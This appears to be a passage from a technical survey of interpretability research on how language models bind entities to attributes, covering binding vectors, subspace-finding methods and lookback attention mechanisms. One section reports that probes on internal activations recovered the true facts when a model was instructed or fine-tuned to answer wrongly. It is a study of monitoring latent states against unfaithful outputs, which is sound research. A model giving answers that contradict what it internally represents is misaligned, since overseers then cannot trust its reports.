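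Feng and Steinhardt found binding vectors in all the sufficiently large models they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and their interventions were more reliable in larger models. Models that process images also show signs of the same scheme. In *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025) found that an object's image tokens and the words that refer to it share a distinct binding ID. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that models use an object's position in the image as its index. Some heads compute the target object's position, and others use it to retrieve the object's features.

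The exception was a multiple-choice task whose prompt listed the options before the question, for instance C for "Negative" and A for "Positive". LLaMA-30b couldn't handle the format, so Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions. They copied activations from a prompt with the two letters exchanged, but only at the end of each option's text and the whitespace after it. This almost completely reversed the answers. If the model had used binding IDs, the copy should have had no effect, because those positions had the same words in the same order in both prompts. The copied activations evidently contained the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call *direct binding*. Direct binding was also possible in the capitals task, where each country follows the name it is bound to, but LLaMA-30b used binding IDs there.

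### Distances between binding vectors

The mean interventions use only labels that the model itself produces. To find out whether other vectors would work, Feng and Steinhardt turned to the smaller LLaMA-13b and estimated two differences from contexts with three pairs. These span a plane in which any point is a candidate label:

$$h_E = \eta\,\Delta_E(1) + \nu\,\Delta_E(2), \qquad h_A = \eta\,\Delta_A(1) + \nu\,\Delta_A(2)$$

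The same two coefficients, $\eta$ and $\nu$, determine the vectors for both the entity and its attribute. In a context with two entity-attribute pairs, the researchers first made the labels identical, then gave one pair a fixed point in the plane and varied the other pair's point across a grid.

Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two points were close and was consistently high when they were far apart. This was true of points between the original labels and of points well outside them, including some with negative coefficients. So the model can use a continuous range of labels rather than a fixed set, as long as the labels are far enough apart.

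Feng and Steinhardt speculated that certain attention heads compare binding vectors, and that the quadratic form behind attention scores supplies the measure of distance. They did not test this. A short calculation shows why the idea is plausible. Suppose that a head scores an entity-side vector $u$ against an attribute-side vector $w$ by $u^\top H w$, for some matrix $H$. With two pairs, the scores of the correct matches minus those of the wrong ones come to

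$$u_0^\top H w_0 + u_1^\top H w_1 - u_0^\top H w_1 - u_1^\top H w_0 = (u_0 - u_1)^\top H\, (w_0 - w_1)$$

Only the differences between the labels remain. Halving the distance on both sides cuts this margin to a quarter, and the margin is zero when the labels coincide. Such a head would produce the pattern on the grid, but other mechanisms could too. An earlier component would also have to bring Bob's binding vector to the last token. Testing the conjecture requires changing the queries and keys themselves. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) later applied mean-difference shifts to them.

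Ravulapalli and Chadha found little evidence that models lose track of long lists because the entity vectors crowd together. They studied ordinary errors, without intervening on the models, using prompts that listed pairs of entities and tasks, followed by 256 tokens of filler and a question. In seven models, they tried to predict each error from the pair's place in the list and from the overlap between the entity vectors. Predictions from place alone scored between 0.593 and 0.843, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding overlap raised the score by at most 0.0048. When a model answered wrongly, it gave the answer belonging to the most overlapping entity only 12 to 19% of the time, against 20% by chance.

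This is evidence against crowding as a general explanation of errors, but it does not directly test the 2023 geometry. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared entity vectors without isolating the binding component, and the vectors for two names can overlap because of what the names mean.

### What mean differences leave open

Averages can only give differences between binding vectors. Adding a constant vector to every $f_E(e)$ and subtracting it from every $b_E(k)$ leaves all the activations unchanged, so more data of this kind can't determine $b_E(k)$ itself. Two pairs give only one direction on each side, and three pairs give at most two, even if the model has many more available.

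Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, say that the earlier method could not identify the binding subspace, which is the full set of directions in which binding vectors can lie, or the relation between the entity-side and attribute-side vectors. In terms of the calculation above, exchanging the pairs shows that $\Delta_E(1)^\top H \Delta_A(1)$ is positive, if a matrix like $H$ exists. Many matrices satisfy that condition, and which other vectors would match depends on the matrix.

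In Tulu-2-13b, a 40-layer model based on Llama 2, Feng and colleagues found that the two vectors of a pair are "not quite the same". Equal vectors would be simpler, because the model would only have to look for the same vector twice. They suggest that the vectors differ because the model uses them at different depths. It seems to fetch the binding ID from the queried name at around layer 15 and use it to find the attribute at around layer 30, and the vector may change in between. They also suspect that mean differences contain systematic errors unrelated to binding. Their method instead estimates $H$ from second derivatives of the model's answer probabilities.

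### What makes a network develop binding IDs

All these experiments used models that were already trained. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch to find out when binding IDs appear. Their binding task uses sequences of five tokens, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", which the network should continue with "tall". The actual tokens are arbitrary and their pairings change every time, so the network can't rely on learned associations between particular tokens.

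Li and Webb intervened at the query position, the last token, rather than at the pairs. They averaged the residual stream there separately over prompts with a question about the first pair and prompts with a question about the second, then subtracted one average and added the other. They estimated the averages on half the entities and tested them on the other half, so the vectors could not work by encoding particular names. In a transformer the size of GPT-2 small, the swap made the model give the other entity's attribute 100% of the time.

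To locate the mechanism, the researchers compared prompts that end in the same entity and have the same answer but list the pairs in opposite orders. Two heads in the first layer carried most of the information about which pair the question was about. Their outputs were similar whenever that pair was in the same position, regardless of the tokens. So the "ID" in this network encodes whether the pair came first or second, and the design can't separate binding ID from order any better than the 2023 experiments could. The swap also tests only the query side, so it doesn't establish that the attribute tokens carry corresponding vectors.

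To reach their main finding, Li and Webb varied the diversity of the training data and measured the *flip rate*, the share of prompts on which the swap produces the expected answer. They repeated this on a second task, in which the network sees one example of a pattern (ABA or ABB) and must complete another by the same rule.

| Task | What varied in training | Least varied | Most varied |
|---|---|---|---|
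| Binding | Share of tokens limited to one role | 44% (all) | 100% (none) |
| Binding | Vocabulary | 23% (5 tokens) | about 100% |
| Pattern | Share of tokens limited to one role | about 0% (all) | 98% (none) |
| Pattern | Vocabulary | 0% (50 tokens) | about 100% (500 or more) |
| Pattern | Training examples | about 0% (200) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
| Pattern | Number of rules | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |

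A token limited to one role might appear only as an entity, never as an attribute. Such regularities let a network succeed by learning facts about particular tokens. On the pattern task, networks trained entirely on role-limited tokens were nearly always right on similar data, but their flip rate was close to zero. This contrast is slightly confounded because Li and Webb measured the flip rate on prompts with the roles reversed, where the networks were also worse at the task itself. The vocabulary results don't have this problem. With 100 tokens and two rules, networks solved the pattern task on new prompts, but the swap worked only 5% of the time.

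With the smallest vocabularies, networks first learned a statistical shortcut, then developed the abstract code long after their accuracy had levelled off. A much smaller transformer, with about half a million parameters instead of 86 million, seemed to skip the shortcut, since its flip rate was already 96% when its accuracy levelled off.

Architecture mattered far less than data. On the pattern task, a transformer with a single shared matrix for queries, keys and values reached a flip rate of 100%, and one that replaced the dot product with a small MLP reached about 90%. A network with no attention reached 100% on both tasks. These are small networks trained on one artificial task at a time, and Li and Webb found only some of the heads that earlier work had identified in large language models. The results still bear on the 2023 conjecture because they show that a network can learn to use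 binding IDs without any query-key comparison. Finding such IDs in a language model's residual stream therefore isn't enough to show that its attention heads compare them.

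## Methods for finding the residual-stream subspace that carries a binding, 2024 to 2026

Mean differences give only a few of the directions binding vectors can lie in. With the whole subspace, a researcher could compare any two tokens and tell whether the model treats them as a pair. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers looked for the subspace by training one to make interchange interventions succeed, by differentiating the model's answers, and by searching the activations for structure, with or without labels. In most of their prompts, the first entity goes with the first attribute and the second with the second, so a subspace that carries only the order of mention would pass many of the tests that one carrying the pairing would.

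### Training a subspace to pass the swap test

An interchange intervention on a subspace needs a projector, and one way to get it is to search for one that makes the intervention work. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach as *distributed alignment search* (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher starts with a small causal model of the task. For the box prompt, the causal model might have one variable, which holds the pair the question is about, and a rule that returns that pair's letter. It predicts the answer when the variable takes its value from a second prompt.

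DAS then looks for a part of the network's activation that behaves like the variable. Write $z$ for the residual stream at a token and $z'$ for its counterpart in the second prompt. DAS rotates both with an orthogonal matrix $R$, replaces the first $r$ coordinates of one with those of the other, and rotates back:

$$\tilde{z} = z + R^\top D_r R\,(z' - z)$$

where $D_r$ is a diagonal matrix with $r$ ones followed by zeros. Since $R^\top D_r R$ is a projector, this is an ordinary subspace replacement, and gradient descent chooses the subspace. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) accordingly describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. The score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of replacements after which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts.

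A toy network shows why the rotation matters. Its first layer turns its two inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes both, and replacing one unit's value gives an output that the causal model doesn't predict. After a rotation by 20 degrees the other way, each input has its own coordinate, and every replacement gives the predicted output.

DAS needs a target answer for every replacement, and it needs the number of dimensions in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual search over dimension counts with a mask learned along with the rotation.

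Even a perfect score doesn't establish what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on two tasks. In the first, a network judged whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal, and the subspace for "these two are equal" could not be split into representations of the separate items. In the second, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. The subspace that seemed to represent the relation between the two words actually represented the words themselves. A supposed binding subspace could also score perfectly while representing something other than the binding. Optimisation may also find directions that change the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

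### The Hessian method

Feng and colleagues raised a different objection, that a subspace learned from labelled activations can capture only the variation in the dataset. Contexts with two pairs, for example, don't show where a third binding vector would lie. Their method instead measures how the model's answers respond to small changes in every direction, including directions that no prompt produces.

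They assume that a low-rank matrix $H$ relates the two kinds of binding vector, so that $b_E(k)^\top H\, b_A(k')$ is high only when $k = k'$. They also assume that content vectors contribute almost nothing to this product, so one can apply $H$ to whole activations. The procedure for estimating $H$ in Tulu-2-13b has four steps.

1. Take a context with two names and two countries, and erase the binding by moving both names' binding vectors to their midpoint, and both countries' vectors to theirs. The mean differences $\Delta_E$ and $\Delta_A$, from 200 contexts, give the size and direction of the move.
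2. Add a small vector $x$ to the first name and subtract it from the second. Do the same to the countries with a vector $y$:

$$z_{E_0} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_E + x, \qquad z_{E_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_E - x$$
$$z_{A_0} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_A + y, \qquad z_{A_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_A - y$$

3. Ask where each person lives and average the probability of the right country over both questions and 20 contexts. Call the result $F(x, y)$. With no perturbation the model can only guess, so $F(0,0) = 0.5$.
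4. Take the mixed second derivative at zero, $H \approx \nabla_x \nabla_y F$.

By the calculation in the previous section, the margin between correct and wrong matches after step 2 is $4\,x^\top H y$. Changing the names alone leaves this margin at zero, because the two countries still have the same label. Only changing the names and countries together restores the binding, so the method needs the mixed derivative, which measures the effect of joint changes, rather than a first derivative.

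To keep the computation manageable, Feng and colleagues use the same $x$ and $y$ at all 40 layers, scaled to the typical size of the activations at each layer. The result is a single 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, which takes about five hours to compute. It summarises everything the model does between the context and the answer, so it is different from the QK matrix of a head. SVD splits it into directions $U$ for entities, directions $V$ for attributes, and a strength for each pair of directions. The method needs only labels for which name goes with which country in some two-pair templates.

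The main test used contexts with three name-country pairs. At every layer, the researchers swapped the parts of two names' activations that lay in the top $k$ directions of $U$, then asked about all three people. A successful swap exchanged the answers for those two people and left the third answer unchanged. The researchers measured success by the lowest of the three accuracies over 200 contexts, and ran the same test on the countries with $V$.

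Fifty directions were enough for all three possible exchanges, including those with the third name, although the matrix came from contexts with only two names. Random subspaces failed at every size because they could not switch the binding without also switching the content. DAS, which the team trained on 128 two-pair examples, could exchange the first and second names but failed to exchange the second and third. As an upper reference (a "skyline"), the team used the plane spanned by the mean differences among all three binding vectors, which they computed from three-pair contexts. The Hessian subspace still did better than this plane at exchanging the second and third names. Feng and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the errors they suspect in the mean differences, or to variation in binding vectors between inputs.

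### From a subspace to a list of propositions

To decide whether two tokens $s$ and $t$ belong together, Feng and colleagues turned the subspace into a similarity score:

$$d(z_s, z_t) = z_s^\top\, U_{(k)}\, S_{(k)}^2\, U_{(k)}^\top\, z_t$$

Here $U_{(k)}$ contains the top 50 entity directions and $S_{(k)}$ contains the matching singular values. The activations come from layer 15. The formula uses the entity directions for both tokens because a pair's two binding vectors may still be equal at that layer.

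In texts about two people, tokens with high similarity mostly belonged to the same person, even when one sentence listed both names and then both countries, or when the text called the people "the former" and "the latter". With three people, the score did not clearly separate the second from the third. This is consistent with the successful exchanges if some of the 50 directions have nothing to do with binding, because exchanging those directions does no harm, but they still contribute to the inner product.

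The *propositional probes* combine this score with linear probes at layer 20, which identify the tokens that name a person, country, occupation or food. The method then assigns each attribute to the name with the highest similarity. Each test text gives each of two people a country, an occupation and a favourite food, making six propositions. The researchers built the probes from template sentences and also tested them on stories that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of texts with all six propositions right. The second is the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions in both the output and the truth, divided by the number in either.

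| Method | Templates | Stories | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.40 / 0.78 |
| Probes with the Hessian score | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.55 / 0.90 | 0.26 / 0.78 |
| Probes with a 50-dimensional DAS subspace | 0.00 / 0.35 | 0.01 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.34 |
| Probes with a random 50-dimensional subspace | 0.00 / 0.33 | 0.00 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.29 |

The random subspace scores about a third on the Jaccard index because the classifiers still find the right words. If half of the six pairings are correct, the output and the truth share three of the nine distinct propositions. DAS scores barely higher. The comparison is a little unfair to DAS, since the Hessian score weights each direction by its squared singular value and the DAS score weights all directions equally. DAS training also rewards successful exchanges, which are weak evidence that the subspace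 works as a measure of similarity.

The probes were more accurate than the model's own answers when the model was instructed or fine-tuned to answer wrongly. With the instruction "Always answer the opposite" in front of the template texts, the probes got all six propositions right in 98% of texts, compared with 7% for direct questioning. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer wrongly in Spanish, the probes had a Jaccard index of 0.68, compared with zero for direct questioning. So information about the pairs can remain in the activations even when the model's answers contradict it.

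### Principal components and the ordering ID

Dai and colleagues (2024) found a direction related to binding with a much simpler method. They collected the residual stream at the box letter in the question (the Z in *Box Z contains the*) from 1,000 prompts, each listing the contents of seven boxes. They then ran PCA, which needs no labels, and used the order of the boxes only to colour the plot. At around layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, the points lined up by ordering ID along the first component, from boxes at the start of the list to boxes at the end. In early and late layers, points with different ordering IDs were mixed together. Two other methods, one of which used labels, gave similar results.

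To find out whether the model uses this direction, the researchers changed the activation at the letter in the question:

$$z^* = z + \alpha B^\top (B z + \beta v)$$

where the rows of $B$ are the principal components, $\beta$ is the number of steps, $v$ is the step size along the first component and $\alpha$ scales the whole edit. For Llama-2-7B they used layer 8, $v = 2.5$ and $\alpha = 3.0$. One example lists coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, each in its own box, and asks about the first.

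| Steps | Object that many places later | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

Dai and colleagues report every answer for three box prompts. In these, 15 of 18 edits produced the expected object, and the other three were off by one place. They say the misses occur because each ordering ID covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size may stay within one range or skip the next. Across the whole dataset, an object's average logit rose as the edit approached the object's place in the list and fell beyond it. Results were similar on five other datasets, about people who sell, apply, move, bring or push things, and in Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

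The method does not determine the step size. Llama-3-8B, for instance, needed a step of 0.65 at layer 10. If the components are unit vectors, the formula also multiplies the starting coordinate by $1 + \alpha$ before adding any steps, so the constants partly compensate for this scaling. A second kind of edit avoids the problem by adding the average difference, inside the subspace, between the first box and a later one. It had a similar effect.

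Three tests suggest that the direction encodes the order of the pairs rather than how far into the text a token is. When the team put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, the coordinate correlated strongly with the ordering ID and almost not at all with the length of the filler. When they repeated some pairs so that boxes with different ordering IDs were at the same token position, the boxes still lined up in order. Finally, they inserted interjections ("ah, ah") after the first pair, enough that a shift in token position would have landed among them, and the edits still led to the later objects.

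These results concern only the question in the prompt. By the time the model has processed the second Z, it could already have looked up Box Z's position in the list, and the first component may be the result of that lookup. The edit changes which item the model looks for, as did Li and Webb's swap at the query position. As Dai and colleagues acknowledge, the edit doesn't show how the tokens in the list represent their own order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues extend their criticism of the weak control in the earlier seven-box experiments to this study.

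### Partial least squares and a grid of cells

One number per pair is not enough when a text gives several facts about each entity. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used short narratives about three entities and four relations. One narrative describes a boot that is manufactured in Mexico, designed in Jordan, exported to Turkey and banned in India, then a radio and a chair with four countries each. Retrieving "Jordan" requires both the product and the relation that the question is about.

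The researchers gave each attribute token two labels: an entity index and a relation index, both numbered in order of introduction. "Jordan" has the labels 1 and 2. They then used *partial least squares* (PLS), a regression method that looks for directions in which the activations vary together with the labels. If the rows of $X$ are activations and the rows of $Y$ are pairs of labels, the first direction $w$ comes from

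$$\max_{\lVert w \rVert = \lVert c \rVert = 1} \operatorname{cov}(Xw,\, Yc)$$

and later components explain what the earlier ones leave over.

The texts were 1,000 narratives in each of five domains, which GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to sound less like templates. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the indices were easiest to predict between layers 10 and 20, with a peak around layer 15. Two to five components were enough for a nearly perfect fit. The attribute tokens formed a rough grid when plotted along the first two components, with the entity index increasing in one direction and the relation index in another. Dai and colleagues call each position in the grid a *cell*. Results for Qwen3-8B were similar.

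A regression on the numbers 1 to 4 favours directions that put the items in that order, so the method partly produces the neat grid. The researchers also fitted other increasing sequences, such as 1, 3, 9, 27, almost as well, and concluded that the model encodes order rather than exact numbers. But four well-separated clusters in three or more dimensions can be fitted linearly to any four numbers. A scrambled sequence such as 1, 3, 2, 4 would have been a better test, because it should be harder to fit if the model encodes only order.

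The interventions are more informative. They used questions of the form "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?", after a text in which Sean lives in Perm and Jose in Berlin. This wording prevents the model from finding the answer by matching a phrase in the text. The team first moved the activation at "Berlin" to 10,000 points across the plane of the first two components and recorded the logit of "Berlin" at each. They repeated this for every attribute in 50 texts. The plane divided into regions, each with the highest logit for the attribute with a particular pair of indices, and the logits fell smoothly towards the edges. In some domains certain regions were missing, probably because two dimensions could not separate them all.

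The edit used to make this map has a scaling factor of −0.4, and by the published formula a negative factor moves the activation away from the target point. The map's regions still show that the logits depend on the coordinates in the plane, but their layout may not match that of the unedited activations.

In the second intervention, the researchers changed one index at a time in the question, using five components at layers 10 to 20. Moving the relation index at "Perm" by one should make the model give a different fact about Jose, and moving the entity index at "Jose" should make it give the same kind of fact about someone else. Both edits lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the expected one. Changing either index at the last token, where the model seems to combine them, had the same effect.

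As a control, they perturbed the attribute tokens along either the PLS directions or random ones. Accuracy fell steeply with the PLS directions and hardly changed with the random ones. This is weaker evidence than the targeted edits, because damaging any information the task requires would lower accuracy, and random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are unlikely to carry much of it. A stricter control would use directions with as much natural variance as the PLS components.

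The subspace does not carry over unchanged from one domain to another. A projection fitted to cities, for example, predicted the indices less well for countries or jobs. Adding a translation vector to the activations improved the predictions, which Dai and colleagues take as a sign that the domains share a structure. However, they computed a separate translation vector for each pair of indices, so choosing the right one requires knowing the indices that the projection is supposed to predict. The translation vector alone sometimes predicted the indices better than the activation did. On a dataset of real documents, predictions were better for texts that resembled the training examples.

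### Binding or order of mention?

A binding vector can be based on order and still represent a binding. Suppose a text introduces Mary and Tom as friends, then says that the latter lives in Spain and the former in Peru. Spain is the first country mentioned, but it belongs to Tom, the second person. The subspace carries the binding if the activation at "Spain" is marked "second", which is Tom's label, and only the order of mention if it is marked "first".

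The direction that Dai and colleagues found in 2024 seems to encode mainly the order in which objects and boxes appear. They replaced sentences like "the apple is in Box E" with wording that mentions both but puts them in different places. The rank correlation between objects and boxes fell only slightly, although the apple and Box E should no longer have had corresponding coordinates if the direction encoded binding. In other prompts they put seven objects into two, three or five boxes, and distance along the first component still helped to identify which object was in which box. But these prompts filled the boxes from left to right, so the order of the objects never conflicted with that of the boxes.

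Feng and colleagues tested crossed pairs like those of Mary and Tom. The propositional probes recovered both pairs in 44% of texts. Assigning each country at random would give 25%, and following the order of mention would give 0%. In 78% of the failures, the probes assigned both countries to the same person, so the output followed the order of mention completely in at most about 12% of all texts. When the researchers required each person to have a different country, accuracy rose to 76%, compared with 50% by chance. They conclude that the Hessian subspace captures both kinds of information.

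The model may mix the two as well. When questioned directly about a differently worded text with crossed pairs, it failed almost completely, because it tended to give the first person's name for both people. Distance in the text had no visible effect on the probes, which worked equally well when a long description separated the name from the country.

PLS depends on its labels, so it is most informative on texts where the labels differ from the order of the attributes. In one set of narratives, Dai and colleagues gave one fact about each of three products and then returned to the first, so the fourth country in the text belongs to the first product. The entity index remained easy to predict, and projections fitted to ordinary texts worked largely as well on these. Projections that captured the attribute's own position in the text would not transfer in this way. The activation at the attribute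 therefore seems to contain information about which entity it belongs to, though this part of the evidence comes from prediction, not interventions.

The relation index passed a similar test. The researchers let the first entity's facts establish the numbering, then shuffled the facts about the other two entities. A projection fitted to the shuffled texts predicted the indices in the original texts with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of around 0.8, and the reverse also worked. Changing the relation index still altered the answers as expected.

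They also tested whether the subspace encodes what the relations mean. In these texts Bob has four jobs, and the relations fall into two groups of similar meaning, with the split after the first, second or third job. If the subspace encoded only position in the list, the similarities would be the same in all three cases. They followed the groups instead, and a random projection showed the pattern less clearly. The groups mostly separate jobs that Bob does from jobs he dislikes, so the subspace may encode the attitude that the text expresses. Because all four jobs belong to Bob, the test does not show how the model represents which person a fact is about.

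The only direct comparison of PLS with the Hessian method uses a gender-bias test by Feng and colleagues. A text says that a nurse lives in one country and a CEO in another, then gives the gender of the person living in each. Half of the 400 texts reverse the last two sentences to rule out shortcuts based on order. Dai and colleagues estimated the scores for the Hessian method and for direct questioning from a bar chart.

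| Method | Gender fits the stereotype | Gender contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Hessian score | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| PLS | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Order of mention alone would give the right answer half the time, so both subspaces must carry some information about the pairing. The higher scores for PLS don't show that it finds a better subspace in general, because its training data used the same sentence template with other words and included labels for the correct entity, while the Hessian came from sentences about names and countries. The table also shows that the model itself was right only 56% of the time when the gender contradicted the stereotype, so information in a subspace need not determine the answer.

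*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) looked for binding in a subspace that an existing technique had already identified, whereas the methods above found their subspaces by searching for binding. This subspace is the small part of the residual stream that relates to what a model can put into words. Intervening there did not change how the models assigned fillers to roles, although the same directions could steer output about roles in two of three models. The directions that carry the binding may therefore be separate from those that carry what a model can report about it.

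None of the methods identifies the heads that read the subspace through their keys. Dai and colleagues found a small set of heads, mostly in the middle layers, that affect the indices at the last token, and disabling them sharply lowered accuracy, but this result concerns what the heads write rather than what their keys read. Lee and colleagues avoid this limitation by using contrastive covariance to look for separate order and lexical subspaces directly in the queries and keys.

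## How queries come to match keys: pointers, addresses and several kinds of match, 2025

In 2025, three groups of researchers studied how the later token's query and the earlier token's key come to carry matching information, and what that information is.

### The lookback mechanism

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern of computation called a *lookback*. Attention heads first copy a piece of reference information, such as an ordering ID, to two later tokens. One copy, the *address*, goes to a token that also holds the *payload*, the information the model may need later. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to the token where the model would use the payload. The pointer forms a query and the address forms a key. If the query and key match, the head attends to the token holding the address, and that token's value brings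 the payload forward. The pointer and address need not be identical vectors.

An induction head needs only one such copy, because a repeated token already carries its own identity, whereas a lookback needs a copy on each side. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this pattern because they process a text before the questions about it, so it helps to put addresses next to any facts a later question might need.

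They studied short stories about what people believe. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must say what Bob believes the bottle contains. Two lookbacks lead to "beer":

1. **Binding lookback.** Bob, the bottle and the beer each have an ordering ID that marks them as the first of their kind. The "beer" token receives copies of "first character" and "first object", which form the address. The payload is the token's own ID, "first drink". In the question, "Bob" and "bottle" have the same two IDs and pass them to the final token, where they form the pointer. The match brings "first drink" to the final token.
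2. **Answer lookback.** "First drink" now serves as the pointer. Its address is the same ID at the "beer" token, and the payload is the word "beer".

The payload of the binding lookback becomes the pointer of the answer lookback. Between the two lookbacks, the final token carries the answer's place in the order but not yet the answer. If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer combines "first character" with "second object" and matches neither address. Under the prompt's instructions, the model should answer "unknown" in such cases.

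### Separating the pointer from the payload

Prakash and colleagues tested this account on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, using 80 pairs of stories per experiment. For the answer lookback, they patched the final token. The original question was about Carla's cup, so the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink. The counterfactual story had new drinks and reversed the order of the people and their containers, so Carla came first and her cup held tea.

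When the researchers copied the final token's residual stream from the counterfactual at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". When they copied it after layer 56, by which point the vector contained the payload, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both prompts. The patch could not have copied it from the counterfactual, which doesn't mention beer, and a vector that encoded "Carla" would have led to coffee. The answer makes sense if the vector carried "first drink" and later heads looked up the first drink in the original story. "Tea" would have been weaker evidence for a pointer because the patch might have copied a finished answer, as would "coffee" because the patch might have had no effect. However, with only two drinks in the story, the model might also say "beer" if the patch only ruled out coffee. Prakash and colleagues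 found the same mechanism when they repeated the experiment with three people, containers and drinks in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which makes this explanation less likely.

For the binding lookback, they used a counterfactual with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced each drink's vector in the original story with the same word's vector from the counterfactual, so "beer" carried the IDs of the second pair and "coffee" those of the first. At layers 33 to 38, this made the model answer with the other drink.

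They also swapped the IDs at their source by patching the names and containers in the story. The answer changed to the other drink when they held the vectors at the drinks fixed, but mostly stayed the same when they let those vectors update, because the address and the pointer then changed together. Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors behaved similarly, in that changing both sides of a pair restored the original answer.

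| Information | Token that carries it | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Character and object IDs | Names and containers in the story | 20–34 |
| Address and payload of the binding lookback | Drinks | 33–38 |
| Pointer of the answer lookback | Final token | 34–52 |
| Payload of the answer lookback | Final token | After 56 |

Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he also knows about the coffee. Patching the sentence that says so changed the answer only at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between these ranges, the researchers had to patch both places at once to change the answer. This is expected if the model uses a lookback, because changing only the address or only the pointer creates a mismatch. The researchers could not establish the payload of this third lookback, but suggest that it is the ordering ID of the person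 Bob observes.

The team found similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, though they patched only whole vectors in those models. In Llama-3-70B they also patched subspaces, which they found by computing the singular vectors of 500 activations and training a mask to select the ones that made the intervention succeed. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, the answer pointer appeared at almost the same layers but in a significantly different subspace. A subspace fitted to one kind of text may therefore miss the same kind of pointer in another.

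Each container in these stories is also filled only once. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) hypothesises that models use a similar lookback when another object is put into a box in a later sentence.

### A test on the queries themselves

Patching the residual stream can't show that a pointer acts through a query, because keys and values are computed from the same stream. Prakash and colleagues found that the query matrices most closely aligned with the pointer's subspace belong to heads in later layers, where the answer lookback should occur, but alignment doesn't show that the heads use the pointer. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its experiments and calls for a test at the level of queries and keys.

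Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, came closer to such a test. In their stories, an object moves while a character either watches or looks away. They measured how the final token's residual stream in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct differed between the two cases, just before 26 heads retrieve the location, and averaged the difference. Adding this average to the residual stream when the character watched made the heads attend more to the old location than the new one. Subtracting it when the character looked away had the opposite effect.

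The researchers then changed the queries of those heads directly. When they restored the original queries but left the difference in the residual stream, the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. Putting only the altered queries into an otherwise unaltered run moved the preference in the same direction as the full edit, but by less. So only part of the signal's effect passes through the queries.

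Related signals seem to serve other tasks, such as judging what an outdated photograph shows. Sahin and colleagues steered 22 earlier heads that detect whether a belief has diverged from the world. On belief questions, directions from the photograph task had slightly more effect than directions from the belief task (23.2 logits against 20.9). On photograph questions, belief directions had 68% of the effect of photograph directions.

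### Position, identity and the reflexive pointer

An ordering ID is enough to find one of two drinks, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models also retrieve items in other ways when lists are longer. The *positional* mechanism matches on order, and the *lexical* mechanism matches on the entity named in the question. In the *reflexive* mechanism, the final token carries a pointer that came from the answer's own token and points back to it.

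To tell these apart, the researchers designed pairs of prompts in which each mechanism leads to a different answer after patching. This is a shortened example:

| | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

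The researchers copied the final token's vector from the counterfactual into the original, at the last layer before retrieval. If that vector encodes "second", the answer should be "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the answer should be "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original. If it encodes a reflexive pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean the patch had no effect.

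The reflexive mechanism solves the harder of the two questions about the box prompt, "What is in box Z?" The key at "jam" can't contain Z, but the Z token in the list can receive a pointer to "jam". This pointer is copied to the Z in the question and then to the final token, where it forms a query that matches the key at "jam", which needs to contain only information about "jam" itself.

The prompts in the table can't separate a reflexive pointer from a finished answer, since both predict "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the counterfactual so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original prompt. If the patch carried a finished answer, the model would still answer "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to match. When they patched the layer before retrieval, the model fell back on a noisy version of the positional mechanism instead of answering "cod".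 When they patched one layer later, it did answer "cod", so it was not simply avoiding words missing from the prompt.

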